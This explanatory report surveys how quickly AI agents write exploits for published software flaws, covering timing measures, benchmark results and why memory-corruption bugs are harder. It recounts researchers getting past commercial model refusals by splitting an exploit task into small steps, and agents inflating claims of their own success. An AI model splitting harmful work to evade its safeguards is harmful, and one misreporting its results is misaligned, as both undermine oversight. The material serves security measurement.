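# How fast AI agents exploit known vulnerabilities and misconfigurations

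## Known vulnerabilities, exploits and the ways their speed is measured

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the program's owner meant to forbid, such as reading another user's files or running their own code on the machine. Vendors repair these flaws with patches, but a patch protects a system only once someone installs it, and much of the harm falls on systems that are still unpatched. Attacking one of these systems requires an exploit, which is a program or input that uses the flaw to gain something forbidden. Writing exploits has long been slow work for a small number of specialists. AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many steps, can now write them in minutes for some published flaws and in hours for harder ones, though they fail on many. These speeds are measured in several different ways that are easy to confuse.

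### From flaw to installed patch

A vulnerability begins when a vendor ships faulty code, and it may sit unnoticed for years. Whoever finds it usually tells the vendor privately and withholds the details for a fixed period. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research, puts that period at 90 days in most cases. Meanwhile, the flaw gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Authorised organisations, many of them the vendors themselves, assign these numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025). At first the entry only reserves the number. The full record, which describes the flaw, appears when the flaw becomes public, usually around the day of the patch. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given system.

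Real cases often depart from this order. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that the vendor's fix came before public disclosure in about 78% of the cases it covered. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* covered 473 flaws that entered the catalogue in 2019 and that attackers later exploited. The most common sequence (number reserved, patch released, flaw first detected by scanners, record published, first attack) fitted only 16% of them. For more than half, exploit code was already available when the CVE record was published. Measured from the record's publication, the time to exploit code for those flaws would be zero or negative, however long the code took to write.

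### Known flaws, zero-days and unsafe settings

A known vulnerability, or N-day, is a publicly disclosed flaw, usually with a patch available, that remains unpatched on some systems. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about, or one that attackers use before a fix exists. A patch helps exploit writers because anyone can locate the flaw by comparing the software before and after the fix, a technique called patch diffing. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a set of timed experiments at the AI company Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days.

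A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting, such as a missing password or an exposed key, that an attacker can abuse without needing a software bug. Under the CVE Program's rules, an insecure default should count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes should not. A database that ships with no password can therefore get a CVE record. If an administrator turns the password off, the same database is just as exposed, but there is no CVE record, disclosure date or patch from which to time an attack.

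### A crash is not yet an exploit

A proof of concept (PoC) is an input that shows a flaw can be triggered, often only by making the program crash. In their tests on the Firefox browser, Xiao and colleagues ran every PoC on the versions from before and after the fix, and accepted it only if it crashed the old version but not the fixed one. This shows that the agent triggered the right bug, but not that it can exploit it.

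An exploit has to gain the attacker either code execution, which means making the target run instructions the attacker chose, or privilege escalation, which means moving from a limited account to full control of a machine. The Firefox grader tested for code execution by hiding a random secret in a file that scripts in the browser engine could not normally reach. If an agent retrieved the secret on the old version only, its exploit had escaped that restriction. For privilege escalation on Windows, the grader checked which account was in control before and after the agent's program ran. Mitigations are built-in defences, such as randomised memory addresses, that leave a flaw in place but make it harder to get from a crash to code execution or privilege escalation.

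Other researchers distinguish exploits from proofs of concept (PoCs) differently. Kenna Security includes working PoCs under "exploit code", and Lbath and colleagues count a full exploit as one form of "proof of vulnerability". A claim that an exploit appeared within two days may therefore refer to a PoC that only crashes a program.

### Five clocks on one flaw

In an invented example, a researcher reports a flaw in a mail server on 2 March, and the vendor publishes the patch and the CVE record at 09:00 on 1 April. At 10:00 on 3 April, a laboratory gives the patch to an AI agent, which has a verified exploit by 10:40. The laboratory keeps the exploit private. On 6 April a stranger posts working exploit code online, and on 10 April a sensor records the first attack. At 14:00 on 21 April an attacker uses the flaw to break into a company that has not patched, and by 16:30 the attacker has copied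 the customer database. The company installs the patch on 25 April.

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development time | the agent receives the task | it has a verified exploit | 40 minutes |
| Disclosure to first public exploit | the vulnerability becomes public | someone publishes exploit code | 5 days |
| Disclosure-to-attack time | the vulnerability becomes public | someone observes the first attack | 9 days |
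| First access to goal | the attacker gets in | the attacker has what they came for | 2.5 hours |
| Time to patch | the fix becomes public | a given system has it installed | 24 days |

Reports that AI exploited this flaw in 40 minutes and that attackers needed nine days could both be accurate, because the two figures measure different things. The 40 minutes depend on the agent and on what the laboratory gave it. The nine days include any time when no attacker was interested, the search for vulnerable servers, and the delay before a sensor detected an attack. If the attackers had used the same agent, making it ten times faster would have saved them 36 minutes out of nine days.

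Disclosure-to-attack time can also be negative. If the first attack had come on 28 March, the interval would have been minus four days and the flaw would have been a zero-day. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, warn that an average over all vulnerabilities mixes zero-days with known flaws, whose intervals have opposite signs. "Time to patch" can also mean the time from the report to the vendor until the vendor's fix, as in one framework they discuss. For the mail server, that would be 30 days.

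The dates used in these measurements are less reliable than the example suggests. Evidence of attacks mostly comes from exploited-vulnerability catalogues (KEVs), which list flaws with evidence of real attacks. The US agency CISA and the company VulnCheck keep separate ones. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, combined several of these catalogues with other sightings. Of 3,756 exploitation dates, 2,401 were just the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 were first-hand detections, nearly all by decoy systems. An earlier run was less accurate because 40% of its "exploitation" dates were the dates when someone published exploit code. Reclassifying them cut the number of flaws apparently attacked before disclosure from 458 to 86.

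The time from disclosure to first public exploit is no more consistent across studies. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an earlier study of 3,164 flaws with public exploit code, in which the median was 2 days and the mean 91, so a minority of very late exploits must have pulled the mean up. Their own median, for flaws with evidence of attacks, is 610 days, counted to the first proof of concept their database happened to record. Unit 42, a threat research group, counted from the patch instead and found an average of 37 days. These figures may all be correct, but none can be used as a measure of how long an exploit takes to develop.

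### What else an attack needs

Writing the exploit is one step of an attack. Xiao and colleagues list finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as further steps that take time and resources. An attacker has to know which reachable machines run the vulnerable version. How the exploit is delivered depends on the flaw. A browser exploit needs a victim to open something, while a privilege-escalation exploit is useless until the attacker has a limited account on the machine. Defenders may notice the attack at any of these points, a difficulty that tests on undefended machines leave out.

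A real exploit may also see little use. In Kenna Security's sample of 473 flaws, all with evidence of exploitation, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected attacks on the typical flaw. Only about 6% of the flaws had attacks detected by at least one organisation in a hundred.

### How long it took people

Xiao and colleagues compare their agents with three cases from before such agents existed. None of the three measures development time, so the comparison is less direct than it appears.

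The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the vulnerability it exploited on 14 March. Those 59 days are the time from patch to mass attack, not the time taken to write the exploit. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) traced the exploits to a theft from the US National Security Agency, and Kerner (2017) dates their public release to 14 April, so the attackers had a ready-made exploit for at least the last four weeks.

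Citrix Bleed was a flaw in Citrix's network gateways that let attackers take over sessions of users who had already logged in. Citrix disclosed it on 10 October 2023, and Tenable's *CVE-2023-4966* noted a public exploit script by 25 October. The time from disclosure to first public exploit was therefore about two weeks, hence the "two weeks" that Xiao and colleagues give. But Mandiant's *Citrix NetScaler ADC/Gateway* (2023) reports attacks going back to late August, which makes the disclosure-to-attack time about minus six weeks.

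The third case is a set of statistics that Xiao and colleagues seem to have reversed. They write that 16 of the 25 N-days in a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, a security firm, took a month or more to exploit. That analysis, *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), covers 60 vulnerabilities, of which attackers first exploited 42%, or about 25, after the patch. Attackers exploited 12% of the 60 within a week of the patch and another 15% within the month, so about 16 were exploited within a month and about nine later. These times again run to the first observed attack, and Metrick and colleagues call their dates conservative because many first attacks go unreported.

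RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of about 200 zero-day exploits, provides the nearest human figure for actual development time. According to the news site Threatpost, the median exploit took 22 days, 71% took no more than 30 days, and the slowest took two and a half years. Timing began once the developers had an exploitable flaw. They had no patch to diff and no patch date to race against, so 22 days is a rough yardstick for N-day work, though a better one than WannaCry.

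### What a timed experiment on an agent involves

A language model on its own only produces text. Lbath and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for a system that plans and runs the whole task itself, even if a person sets up the target or steps in when it gets stuck. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and checks its work. In the Firefox tests, the harness was an isolated Linux environment with a command line, a text editor and no internet access. The agent received the published code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and the old and new versions of the engine. Xiao and colleagues removed the test Mozilla's developers had written for the fix, because the agent might have learned from it how to trigger the bug.

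A trial is one attempt from a clean start. A model can take a different path each time, so experimenters run several trials and cap each one with a time limit or a budget of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The Firefox budget was three million tokens per trial. An agent that exhausts its budget fails the trial, though it might have succeeded with a larger budget.

Xiao and colleagues timed each trial from when the agent received the task until it declared itself done or ran out of tokens. For each flaw, they reported the fastest success among three trials. If one trial succeeded in 30 minutes, another succeeded in 90, and the third failed after two hours, the published time would be 30 minutes, but someone who ran a single trial would have had a one-in-three chance of seeing that result. For full exploits, they added the fastest PoC time to the fastest time from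 PoC to exploit, so both parts of the total are best cases.

Measured times may also exclude preparatory work. For the Windows tests, Xiao and colleagues prepared readable reconstructions of the compiled programs and comparisons of the old and new versions, which took about two hours for all the files. They also switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it.

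## Simple flaws and misconfigurations that take minutes to exploit

Abusing a misconfiguration takes no exploit. If a database accepts connections without a password, an attacker can connect with the same client program the owner uses and read the data. If a web page exposes a secret key, the attacker can copy it. The attacker mainly has to notice the unsafe setting and know what it gives access to, and the software's manual often explains both.

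Some software bugs, many of them in web applications, are nearly as easy to exploit. In a missing-authentication flaw, the server carries out a sensitive request without checking who sent it. In an injection flaw, the program pastes a visitor's input into a command or a database query, and part of that input runs as an instruction. In a path traversal flaw, the program builds a file name from the visitor's input and can return a file from outside the intended folder.

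Flaws like these suit an agent that works by trial and error. The same request to the same version of the software nearly always has the same effect, and there are no randomised memory addresses to guess. The server replies within moments, often with an error message that shows what went wrong, so the agent can correct its request and try again. The attack may take only one or two requests. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark built on bugs in a browser's JavaScript engine, describes web exploitation as "essentially a single-step outcome", meaning that the agent either gets the protected file or database or fails to.

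There are few direct timings of agents exploiting misconfigurations. Researchers usually choose their targets from CVE records, which most misconfigurations lack, so the closest cases in their tests are missing-authentication flaws.

### A pipeline that takes 10 to 15 minutes

In *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?* (August 2025), security researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet described an automated pipeline that wrote exploits for newly published flaws in open-source packages. They report that a full run for one CVE, from fetching the public advisory to checking the exploit, took 10 to 15 minutes and cost about $1. That time excludes building the pipeline, and the targets ran in undefended sandboxes.

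The pipeline first looked up the advisory in GitHub's database as well as the US government's, because GitHub's entries name the code repository and the affected and fixed versions. It then downloaded the repository and extracted the patch by comparing the two versions. A language model used the advisory and the patch to answer a fixed series of questions about how an attacker could reach the flaw and what input would trigger it, then summarized its answers in a report for the next stage.

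An open-source package is often a library, which does nothing until another program uses it. One agent therefore wrote a small application that used the vulnerable version, and a second agent wrote an exploit for that application. Weiss and Khayet had first given both jobs to one agent, which mixed them up and sometimes rewrote the application in Python although the package was in Ruby. The pipeline ran the application and the exploit in separate sandboxes and returned the results, including any errors, to the agents for another try.

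This loop produced false successes. The agents sometimes wrote a new bug into the test application and exploited that instead of the published flaw. Weiss and Khayet therefore added a final stage that also ran every exploit against the patched version of the package and, as in the Firefox tests, rejected any that still worked.

The pipeline had produced 10 working exploits when Weiss and Khayet published their account. They do not say how many CVEs they tried, so the success rate is unknown. If the $1 is the price of a single run, any failed runs would raise the average cost of a working exploit above $1. In one example, involving a Ruby library for encrypted tokens, the agent's program showed that the flaw was real but did not attempt the brute-force guessing that the agent's makers had hoped to see, so it is closer to a proof of concept than an exploit.

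Weiss and Khayet argue that a larger version of their pipeline could work through the 130 or so CVEs published each day. At 10 to 15 minutes each, 130 runs take 22 to 33 hours, so two copies running in parallel would keep up, for about $130 a day. However, the pipeline needs public source code and a public patch, and many CVEs concern closed-source products. It also attacked only applications it had written itself. A real attacker would still have to find a program in use that calls the library in the vulnerable way.

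Commercial models refused some of this work at first, and Weiss and Khayet started with small open-weight models on their own laptops. The refusals stopped once they divided the task into many small steps, and the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4 then gave the best results. Press coverage made the pipeline sound faster than it was. Fanatical Futurist's headline was *AI helps criminals exploit CVE vulnerabilities 5 minutes after publication* (2025), but Weiss and Khayet do not claim in their own account that AI helps criminals or that exploitation happens five minutes after publication.

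Builders of later pipelines report roughly similar times. Resilient Cyber's *Exploited in Minutes* reports that a system called MOAK exploited one flaw in the web framework React in 21 minutes, given only its CVE number. A flag hidden in the target confirmed success. Exploit Intel's *72 hours 24 CVEs the CVEForge stress test* says a typical run of its own system takes about forty minutes, although 24 CVEs in 72 hours averages one every three hours.

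### GPT-4 with and without a description

All of these systems start from a public description of the flaw. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how much the description helps. It tested GPT-4 on 15 known vulnerabilities, most of them in web applications, using a simple 91-line agent with a browser, a command line, a code interpreter and web search. With the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five tries. Without it, it exploited one (7%). Nine other models exploited none even with the description.

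Fang and colleagues measured the number of actions and the cost, but not the time taken. Runs succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per successful exploit. The researchers compared this with $25 for a human expert, but they assumed the expert would take half an hour and did not time anyone.

Simple exploits sometimes took many steps. A flaw in a ticket reservation system exposed a secret key, and a single web request was apparently enough to collect it. GPT-4 still took 35 actions on average in that trial, compared with 11 for a flaw that let a program break out of its software container. Navigating a website could take much of the agent's effort, as in one successful attack on a WordPress plugin, where 70 of the 100 steps were navigation.

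Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, but their figures only partly support this. Without a description of the vulnerability, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. The description must therefore have helped GPT-4 exploit flaws as well as find them.

The description may have helped because it told the agent what to look up. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long and all linked from the official database entries. Since the agent could search the web, he argues, it was probably reusing those exploits rather than writing its own. When he gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because the description left out a detail that was in the public exploit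 code. If Rohlf is right, part of the drop from 87% to 7% occurred because the agent no longer knew what to search for. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts from the public at OpenAI's request and, according to Rohlf, did not release the agent's code or output either, so outsiders cannot determine whether he is right.

Fifteen flaws is also a very small sample. Even if it were random, 13 successes out of 15 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 62% to 96%, and one success out of 15 with a rate of about 1% to 30% (95% confidence intervals). These ranges do not overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But Fang and colleagues did not choose the flaws at random. They kept only open-source flaws that they could reproduce, so neither success rate is a reliable estimate for vulnerabilities in general.

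### The same kind of test in 2026

More recent tests withhold public exploits from the agent. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of the same name on CVE-Bench, a collection of 40 critical web vulnerabilities that became public in May and June 2024. Each comes as a running application with an automatic check for the results of a successful attack, such as a new file on the server or an altered database. AXE divides the work among agents that plan, read source code and carry out the attack. All of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, before any of the flaws became public. The agents had no internet access and received the type of weakness, its location in the source code and the code itself, but no advisory text, patch or exploit.

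AXE exploited 12 of the 40 flaws within five attempts, but only four without the source code and the hints. The hints were unusually good because Sajadi and colleagues worked out each flaw's location by hand from patches, advisories and public exploits. *PenForge* (2026), which describes another team of agents, reports 12 of 40 without hints, so better agent design can make up for some missing information.

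By November 2026 an open-weight model had solved nearly all of the tasks in CVE-Bench. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, ran GLM-5.2 in a system that tests up to three lines of attack in parallel and keeps a shared record of what has worked and what has failed. It solved 97.5% of the tasks without a description and all of them with one, in a single run each. CVE-Bench labels its no-description setting "zero-day", although every flaw in the benchmark is public.

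| System | What the agents received besides the running application | Success in one attempt | Success within five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sajadi and colleagues, AXE without hints | nothing | 7.5% | 10% |
| *PenForge* | nothing | – | 30% |
| Sajadi and colleagues, one agent | source code, type and location of the flaw | 15% | 17.5% |
| Sajadi and colleagues, AXE | source code, type and location of the flaw | 25% | 30% |
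| Wang and colleagues | no description of the flaw | 97.5% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | description of the flaw | 100% | – |

The rise is too large to put down to luck, but the flaws were more than two years old by November 2026, so GLM-5.2 may have seen write-ups of them in training, which GPT-4o could not have done. Wang and colleagues also allowed eight hours per task, so some of the successful exploits may have taken far longer than a few minutes.

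*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses newer flaws. Its benchmark, WebExploitGym, contains 25 vulnerabilities in real web applications, all disclosed between February 2025 and September 2026. All but one are labelled as missing authentication, path traversal or some form of injection. The applications range from about 5,000 lines of code to almost two million. In the Ulysses system, one agent plans possible attacks, others try them in parallel, and another reviews the failures before the next round. The agents can read the source code but can reach the running application only over the network.

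Ulysses exploited 10 of the 25 targets when given the basic facts of the advisory (the type of flaw, the affected component and the effect to aim for). It exploited four with no advisory, and only three when given warnings from Semgrep, an automatic code scanner. Oke and colleagues ran each target once per condition, so a repeat could give somewhat different counts.

A description helped here too, but it multiplied the successes by 2.5, compared with 13 in the GPT-4 study. Existing exploits also explain less of the result, since Ulysses exploited four of the 11 flaws that had no public exploit and six of the 14 that had one. Rohlf's objection is therefore much weaker against this study, though memory may still play a part, because *ULYSSES* gives conflicting accounts of whether the models' training ended before or after the disclosures.

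For example, the advisory helped the agents exploit a flaw in rConfig, one of the 25 applications, that lets a logged-in user download files from outside the intended folder. Without the advisory, the planning agent found the faulty code, but a component that protects other parts of the application misled it, and it never established that the flaw was reachable. With the advisory's facts, the agents focused on the right feature and produced a working exploit.

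### Who decides that an exploit worked

Agents are poor judges of their own success. On a separate set of 339 small artificial test cases, Oke and colleagues let the agents report which flaws they had exploited. Only 42% of the Ulysses agents' claims were correct, compared with 19% for a simpler single agent with the same tools. A study that took such claims at face value would report more than double the true success rate.

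WebExploitGym uses a separate program to decide whether an exploit succeeded. Like the Firefox grader, the program plants random secrets for the agent to retrieve, here in the application's files and database. To prove code execution, the agent must make the target connect to a listener that the agent's own machine cannot contact. The researchers then reran every finished exploit and inspected it by hand.

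This kind of check confirms that the attack had its effect, but it may not show which flaw was responsible. *PenForge* reports that agents logged in as administrator through a vulnerability that CVE-Bench lists as a way into the database. The vulnerability was the same in that case, but an agent could also happen to exploit an unrelated bug and get credit for the listed one. When the agents had an advisory or scanner findings, Oke and colleagues therefore also required the successful request to match the published flaw.

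Sajadi and colleagues report the number of rounds of planning and attack, an average of 1.67 for each flaw that AXE exploited, but not running times. Oke and colleagues report neither time nor cost per exploit; the nearest figure is a limit of five minutes per line of attack on the artificial cases. Weiss and Khayet report a time but no success rate. It is well supported that agents can exploit some web flaws in minutes, but these studies do not show what fraction of web flaws agents can exploit that quickly.

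### Where quick exploitation breaks down

Researchers leave many flaws out of these tests because they cannot get the software running. Fang and colleagues excluded closed-source products, as well as open-source ones with unspecified dependencies or broken installation files. The published success rates therefore describe software that is fairly easy to install. Installation problems hinder attackers less than testers because an attacker's target is already running, though an attacker who wants to rehearse needs a copy too.

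Once the software runs, most failures come from agents misunderstanding the flaw or the application. Sajadi and colleagues reviewed the records of 25 flaws that AXE failed to exploit and found that some failures had more than one cause. In 15 cases the agents had misread what the flaw allowed, in 11 they had attacked the wrong part of the application or sent the wrong kind of request, and in 11 they had not met a condition the attack depended on. Wrong input or a badly formed request played a part in only six.

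Five of the 11 unmet conditions were required logins. The agents found the vulnerable code and attacked it directly, ignoring that only a logged-in user, or one with a particular role, could reach it. Oke and colleagues likewise found that flaws behind a login remained difficult, even though WebExploitGym gives the agent any credentials the attack requires. The rConfig exploit, for example, starts from a working administrator account. A real attacker would first have to register an account or guess or steal credentials, and the reported times and success rates do not include that step.

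Three more of the 11 were due to configuration settings or optional features. An attacker can exploit one vulnerability in CVE-Bench only after sending a request that relaxes a security setting. The server's replies showed that the setting was blocking the attack, but AXE's agents kept sending the blocked request. But if a vulnerable feature is off and an attacker cannot turn it on, the system is safe from that flaw even if it runs a version that the CVE record lists as affected.

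Stronger agents evidently overcome many of these errors, since Wang and colleagues' system solved almost everything in the same benchmark. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested models first on single vulnerable applications, then in conditions closer to those around a real server. On the single applications, some models did well at database injection and at reading protected files. Many struggled when they had to pick out the vulnerable machines on a network that also contained hardened ones. All of them failed a task that chained three flaws together, and none got past an up-to-date web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests before they reach the application. The paper was published in February 2026, so current models may do better.

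## Why memory-corruption flaws take longer

By November 2026 an AI agent had exploited nearly every web flaw in CVE-Bench, but agents still fail on most memory-corruption flaws. One of the largest tests of these is *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 patched flaws. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives the model's score as 42.4%, with safeguards off and no time limit. It lists OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 30.3% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 at 30.4%. In May 2026 the best score was 17.5%, with a two-hour limit per flaw.

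OpenAI does not report how long individual successes took, but it says its models are fast enough that a six-hour limit has "little impact". Most of the successes therefore probably took less than six hours.

A memory-corruption flaw lets an input make a program read or write memory that it should not. Such flaws are common in software written in C and C++, including browsers and operating systems, because these languages rely on the programmer to keep every memory access within bounds. Corrupting a program's memory usually just crashes it, so an attacker who wants to do more must build the rest of the exploit. This takes more work than exploiting an injection flaw in a web application, where the application carries out the attacker's request much as it would any other.

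### From a crash to code execution

An attacker starts by triggering the flaw, which means finding an input that reaches the faulty code and makes it misbehave. For example, the code might write a few bytes past the end of a block of memory. Those bytes often overwrite something the program needs, and the program crashes. The attacker then has a proof of concept but does not yet control the program.

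To gain limited control, the attacker arranges for the stray bytes to land on useful data. If the bytes increase the stored length of a neighbouring object, for example, the program will read past the object's end whenever the attacker asks it to. Exploit writers call a repeatable ability like this a primitive.

A limited primitive reaches only nearby memory, so the attacker uses it to build stronger ones, ideally the ability to read and write anywhere in the program's memory. The attacker can then redirect the program by changing a stored address that determines which instructions run next. If the attacker also chooses what runs there, the result is code execution.

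Mitigations hinder exploitation at several points. Address randomisation changes where code and data sit in memory each time the program starts, so the attacker first has to make the program leak an address. A stack canary is a secret value placed next to data that an overflow might overwrite, and the program stops if the value has changed. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, keeps the objects that web pages create in an isolated region called the heap sandbox. An attacker who controls that whole region still has to escape it to reach the rest of the engine's memory.

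Wang, Schiller and colleagues trace one V8 exploit by GPT-5.4 through these stages. The agent received a five-line script that crashed a debug build of V8, which has extra internal checks, but produced a harmless error message on the ordinary build. The agent worked out which property of the input mattered and changed the script until V8 read past the end of an object. It then extended this to read any memory in the process, and finally made V8 run a program that printed a secret. With the mitigations on, the same model failed because it could no longer calculate the addresses it needed and the sandboxes blocked the later steps.

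### Unknown layouts, races and silent failures

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing where objects are in memory. An object's position depends on everything the program has stored and discarded before, so an exploit writer has to steer the program into a predictable arrangement. Agents often rely instead on one arrangement they have observed, and the exploit fails on the next run. *ExploitBench* reports that in tests on V8 bugs, agents submitted 429 inputs that contained fixed addresses, and all of them failed when the grader repeated them with a new memory layout.

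Some flaws are race conditions, which appear only when two parts of a program use the same data in the wrong order. The attacker cannot fully control the timing, so even a correct exploit may fail many times before it works, and a failed attempt does not prove that the approach was wrong.

An agent exploiting a memory-corruption flaw also gets poorer feedback than one attacking a web server. A crashed program leaves an address and perhaps a fragment of its memory, and many different mistakes can cause the same crash. Some flaws don't crash the program at all. For example, V8 compiles frequently used JavaScript into machine code, and a bug in that compiler may silently produce wrong instructions. Lee and Brumley found that such bugs rarely triggered the usual crash detectors.

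These problems are all worst in the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and every running program. According to Wang, Schiller and colleagues, programs running at the same time share the kernel's memory pool and constantly disturb its layout. Many kernel flaws are race conditions, so triggering them depends on timing. The kernel's behaviour can differ so much between versions and configurations that an exploit needs a new strategy for each build. Watching a kernel from inside requires a special setup, and a kernel crash leaves very little information.

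### Two hours per flaw

*ExploitGym* has 520 tasks in userspace programs (ordinary software that runs outside the kernel), 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each task, the agent received the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. Timing therefore began after someone else had completed the first stage. As in the Firefox tests, success meant retrieving a secret that the agent could not otherwise access. A second AI agent checked that each success used the intended flaw.

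In the main run, in May 2026, Wang, Schiller and colleagues switched off the mitigations and gave each model one two-hour attempt per task. They also switched off the filters that model providers use to block attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. GPT-5.4 came third with 54, and no other model solved more than 15. The researchers later re-ran the solved tasks with the mitigations on.

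| Target | Tasks | Mythos Preview, mitigations off | Mythos Preview, solved tasks re-run with mitigations on | GPT-5.5, mitigations off | GPT-5.5, solved tasks re-run with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Successful runs took an average of 54.7 minutes for Mythos Preview and 49.6 for GPT-5.5. These averages exclude failed runs, including any that would have succeeded after the two-hour limit. Counting failures, Mythos Preview averaged 102 minutes per task across all 898 tasks, which amounts to nearly ten hours of agent time per working exploit. GPT-5.5 took nearly nine hours per exploit. The agents can work in parallel, so an attacker with enough money need not wait that long. A successful GPT-5.5 run cost about $23, but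 the cost of all its runs came to about $260 per working exploit.

Running out of time accounts for fewer than half of the failures. GPT-5.5 failed on 87% of tasks and hit the time limit on 36%, while Mythos Preview failed on 83% and hit the limit on 24%. Some agents gave up early. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, and its records show that it often declared a flaw unexploitable and stopped. It may sometimes have been right, since most of the benchmark's tasks have no known exploit. For the same reason, nobody knows the highest possible score.

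Other runs compromised the target just as fully but counted as failures because the agent exploited a different flaw from the intended one. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret this way on 69 more tasks and GPT-5.5 on 90 more. Usually the agent had noticed a more convenient bug nearby while studying the intended flaw. Sometimes it gave up on the intended flaw and searched the program for others.

How much harder the kernel tasks are than the others depends on the model. Mythos Preview solved 21% of the userspace tasks, 21% of the V8 tasks and 6% of the kernel tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 14%, 15% and 11%. The other five models had two kernel successes between them. Some of the kernel flaws come from a Google competition where someone had already exploited them, while most of the userspace flaws come from automated testing that looks for crashes. This selection favours the kernel tasks, so the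 raw rates probably understate how much harder kernels are to exploit.

To test the effect of more time, the researchers gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first half hour and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview's total rose steeply in the first hour and was still rising well after the second. The average of 54.7 minutes therefore depends partly on the two-hour limit, since a longer limit would include slower successes.

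### The same flaws with mitigations on

With the mitigations on, Mythos Preview kept 45 of its 157 successes and GPT-5.5 kept 21 of its 120. The other models kept three in total. Mythos Preview did best on V8, where it kept 17 of 38.

Part of this drop may come from ordinary variation between attempts rather than the mitigations. In *ExploitBench*, when Mythos Preview achieved code execution on a V8 bug at least once in three attempts, it typically did so in two of the three. If results on the ExploitGym tasks varied similarly, repeating the successful tasks under the same conditions might have lost about a third of the successes. Mythos Preview lost 71%, so the mitigations clearly helped, but by less than the table suggests. The researchers did not re-run the tasks that failed the first time, a few of which might have succeeded with mitigations on.

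The agents that succeeded used known weaknesses in the mitigations. Some exploits obtained a leaked address or guessed the unpredictable part of an address, and others used known ways out of V8's heap sandbox. Wang, Schiller and colleagues conclude that current mitigations alone are probably not enough against such agents. That is fair for the strongest models, but four of the seven models had no successes left in the same re-runs.

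### A ladder of partial successes

A pass-or-fail test gives the same score to an agent that never triggered the flaw and one that failed at the last step. *ExploitBench* instead grades 16 separate abilities, arranged in five tiers. It uses 41 bugs in V8 and leaves V8's standard mitigations on, including the heap sandbox. The agent receives the patch and a short description but no triggering input, so it has to find one itself. Each model got three attempts per bug, of up to 300 turns each. A turn is one round of thinking followed by one tool call.

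| Tier | How the grader checks it | Bugs reached by Mythos Preview | Bugs reached by GPT-5.5 | Average time for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the patched code | records which lines ran | 41 | 41 | 21 minutes |
| Triggering the bug | compares the versions before and after the fix | 37 | 27 | 38 minutes |
| Controlling memory inside the sandbox | plants random values to find or change | 35 | 13 | 76 minutes |
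| Controlling memory or leaking addresses outside it | plants values elsewhere and checks leaked addresses | 21 | 2 | 125 minutes |
| Code execution | sets a random name that only attacker-chosen instructions can copy | 18 | 0 | – |

The times run from the start of an attempt until the agent first demonstrated any ability in the tier. Each average includes only the attempts that reached the tier, so each row covers a different set of attempts. With mitigations on, Mythos Preview took about two hours on average to escape the sandbox, which was the full time limit in ExploitGym's main run. Its runs cost $204 each on average. Dividing their total cost by the 18 bugs on which it achieved code execution gives about $1,400 per bug.

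The eight publicly available models could reach the faulty code and often trigger the bug, but they nearly always stopped at the sandbox. GPT-5.5 redirected the engine on one bug and achieved code execution on it only when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software. These models did better on bugs in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript, than on bugs in V8's compiler. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds. Prompts that told it to keep going or wrap up reduced its total from 18 bugs to 16, but some of the 16 were new, so *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) counts 21 bugs across the two conditions.

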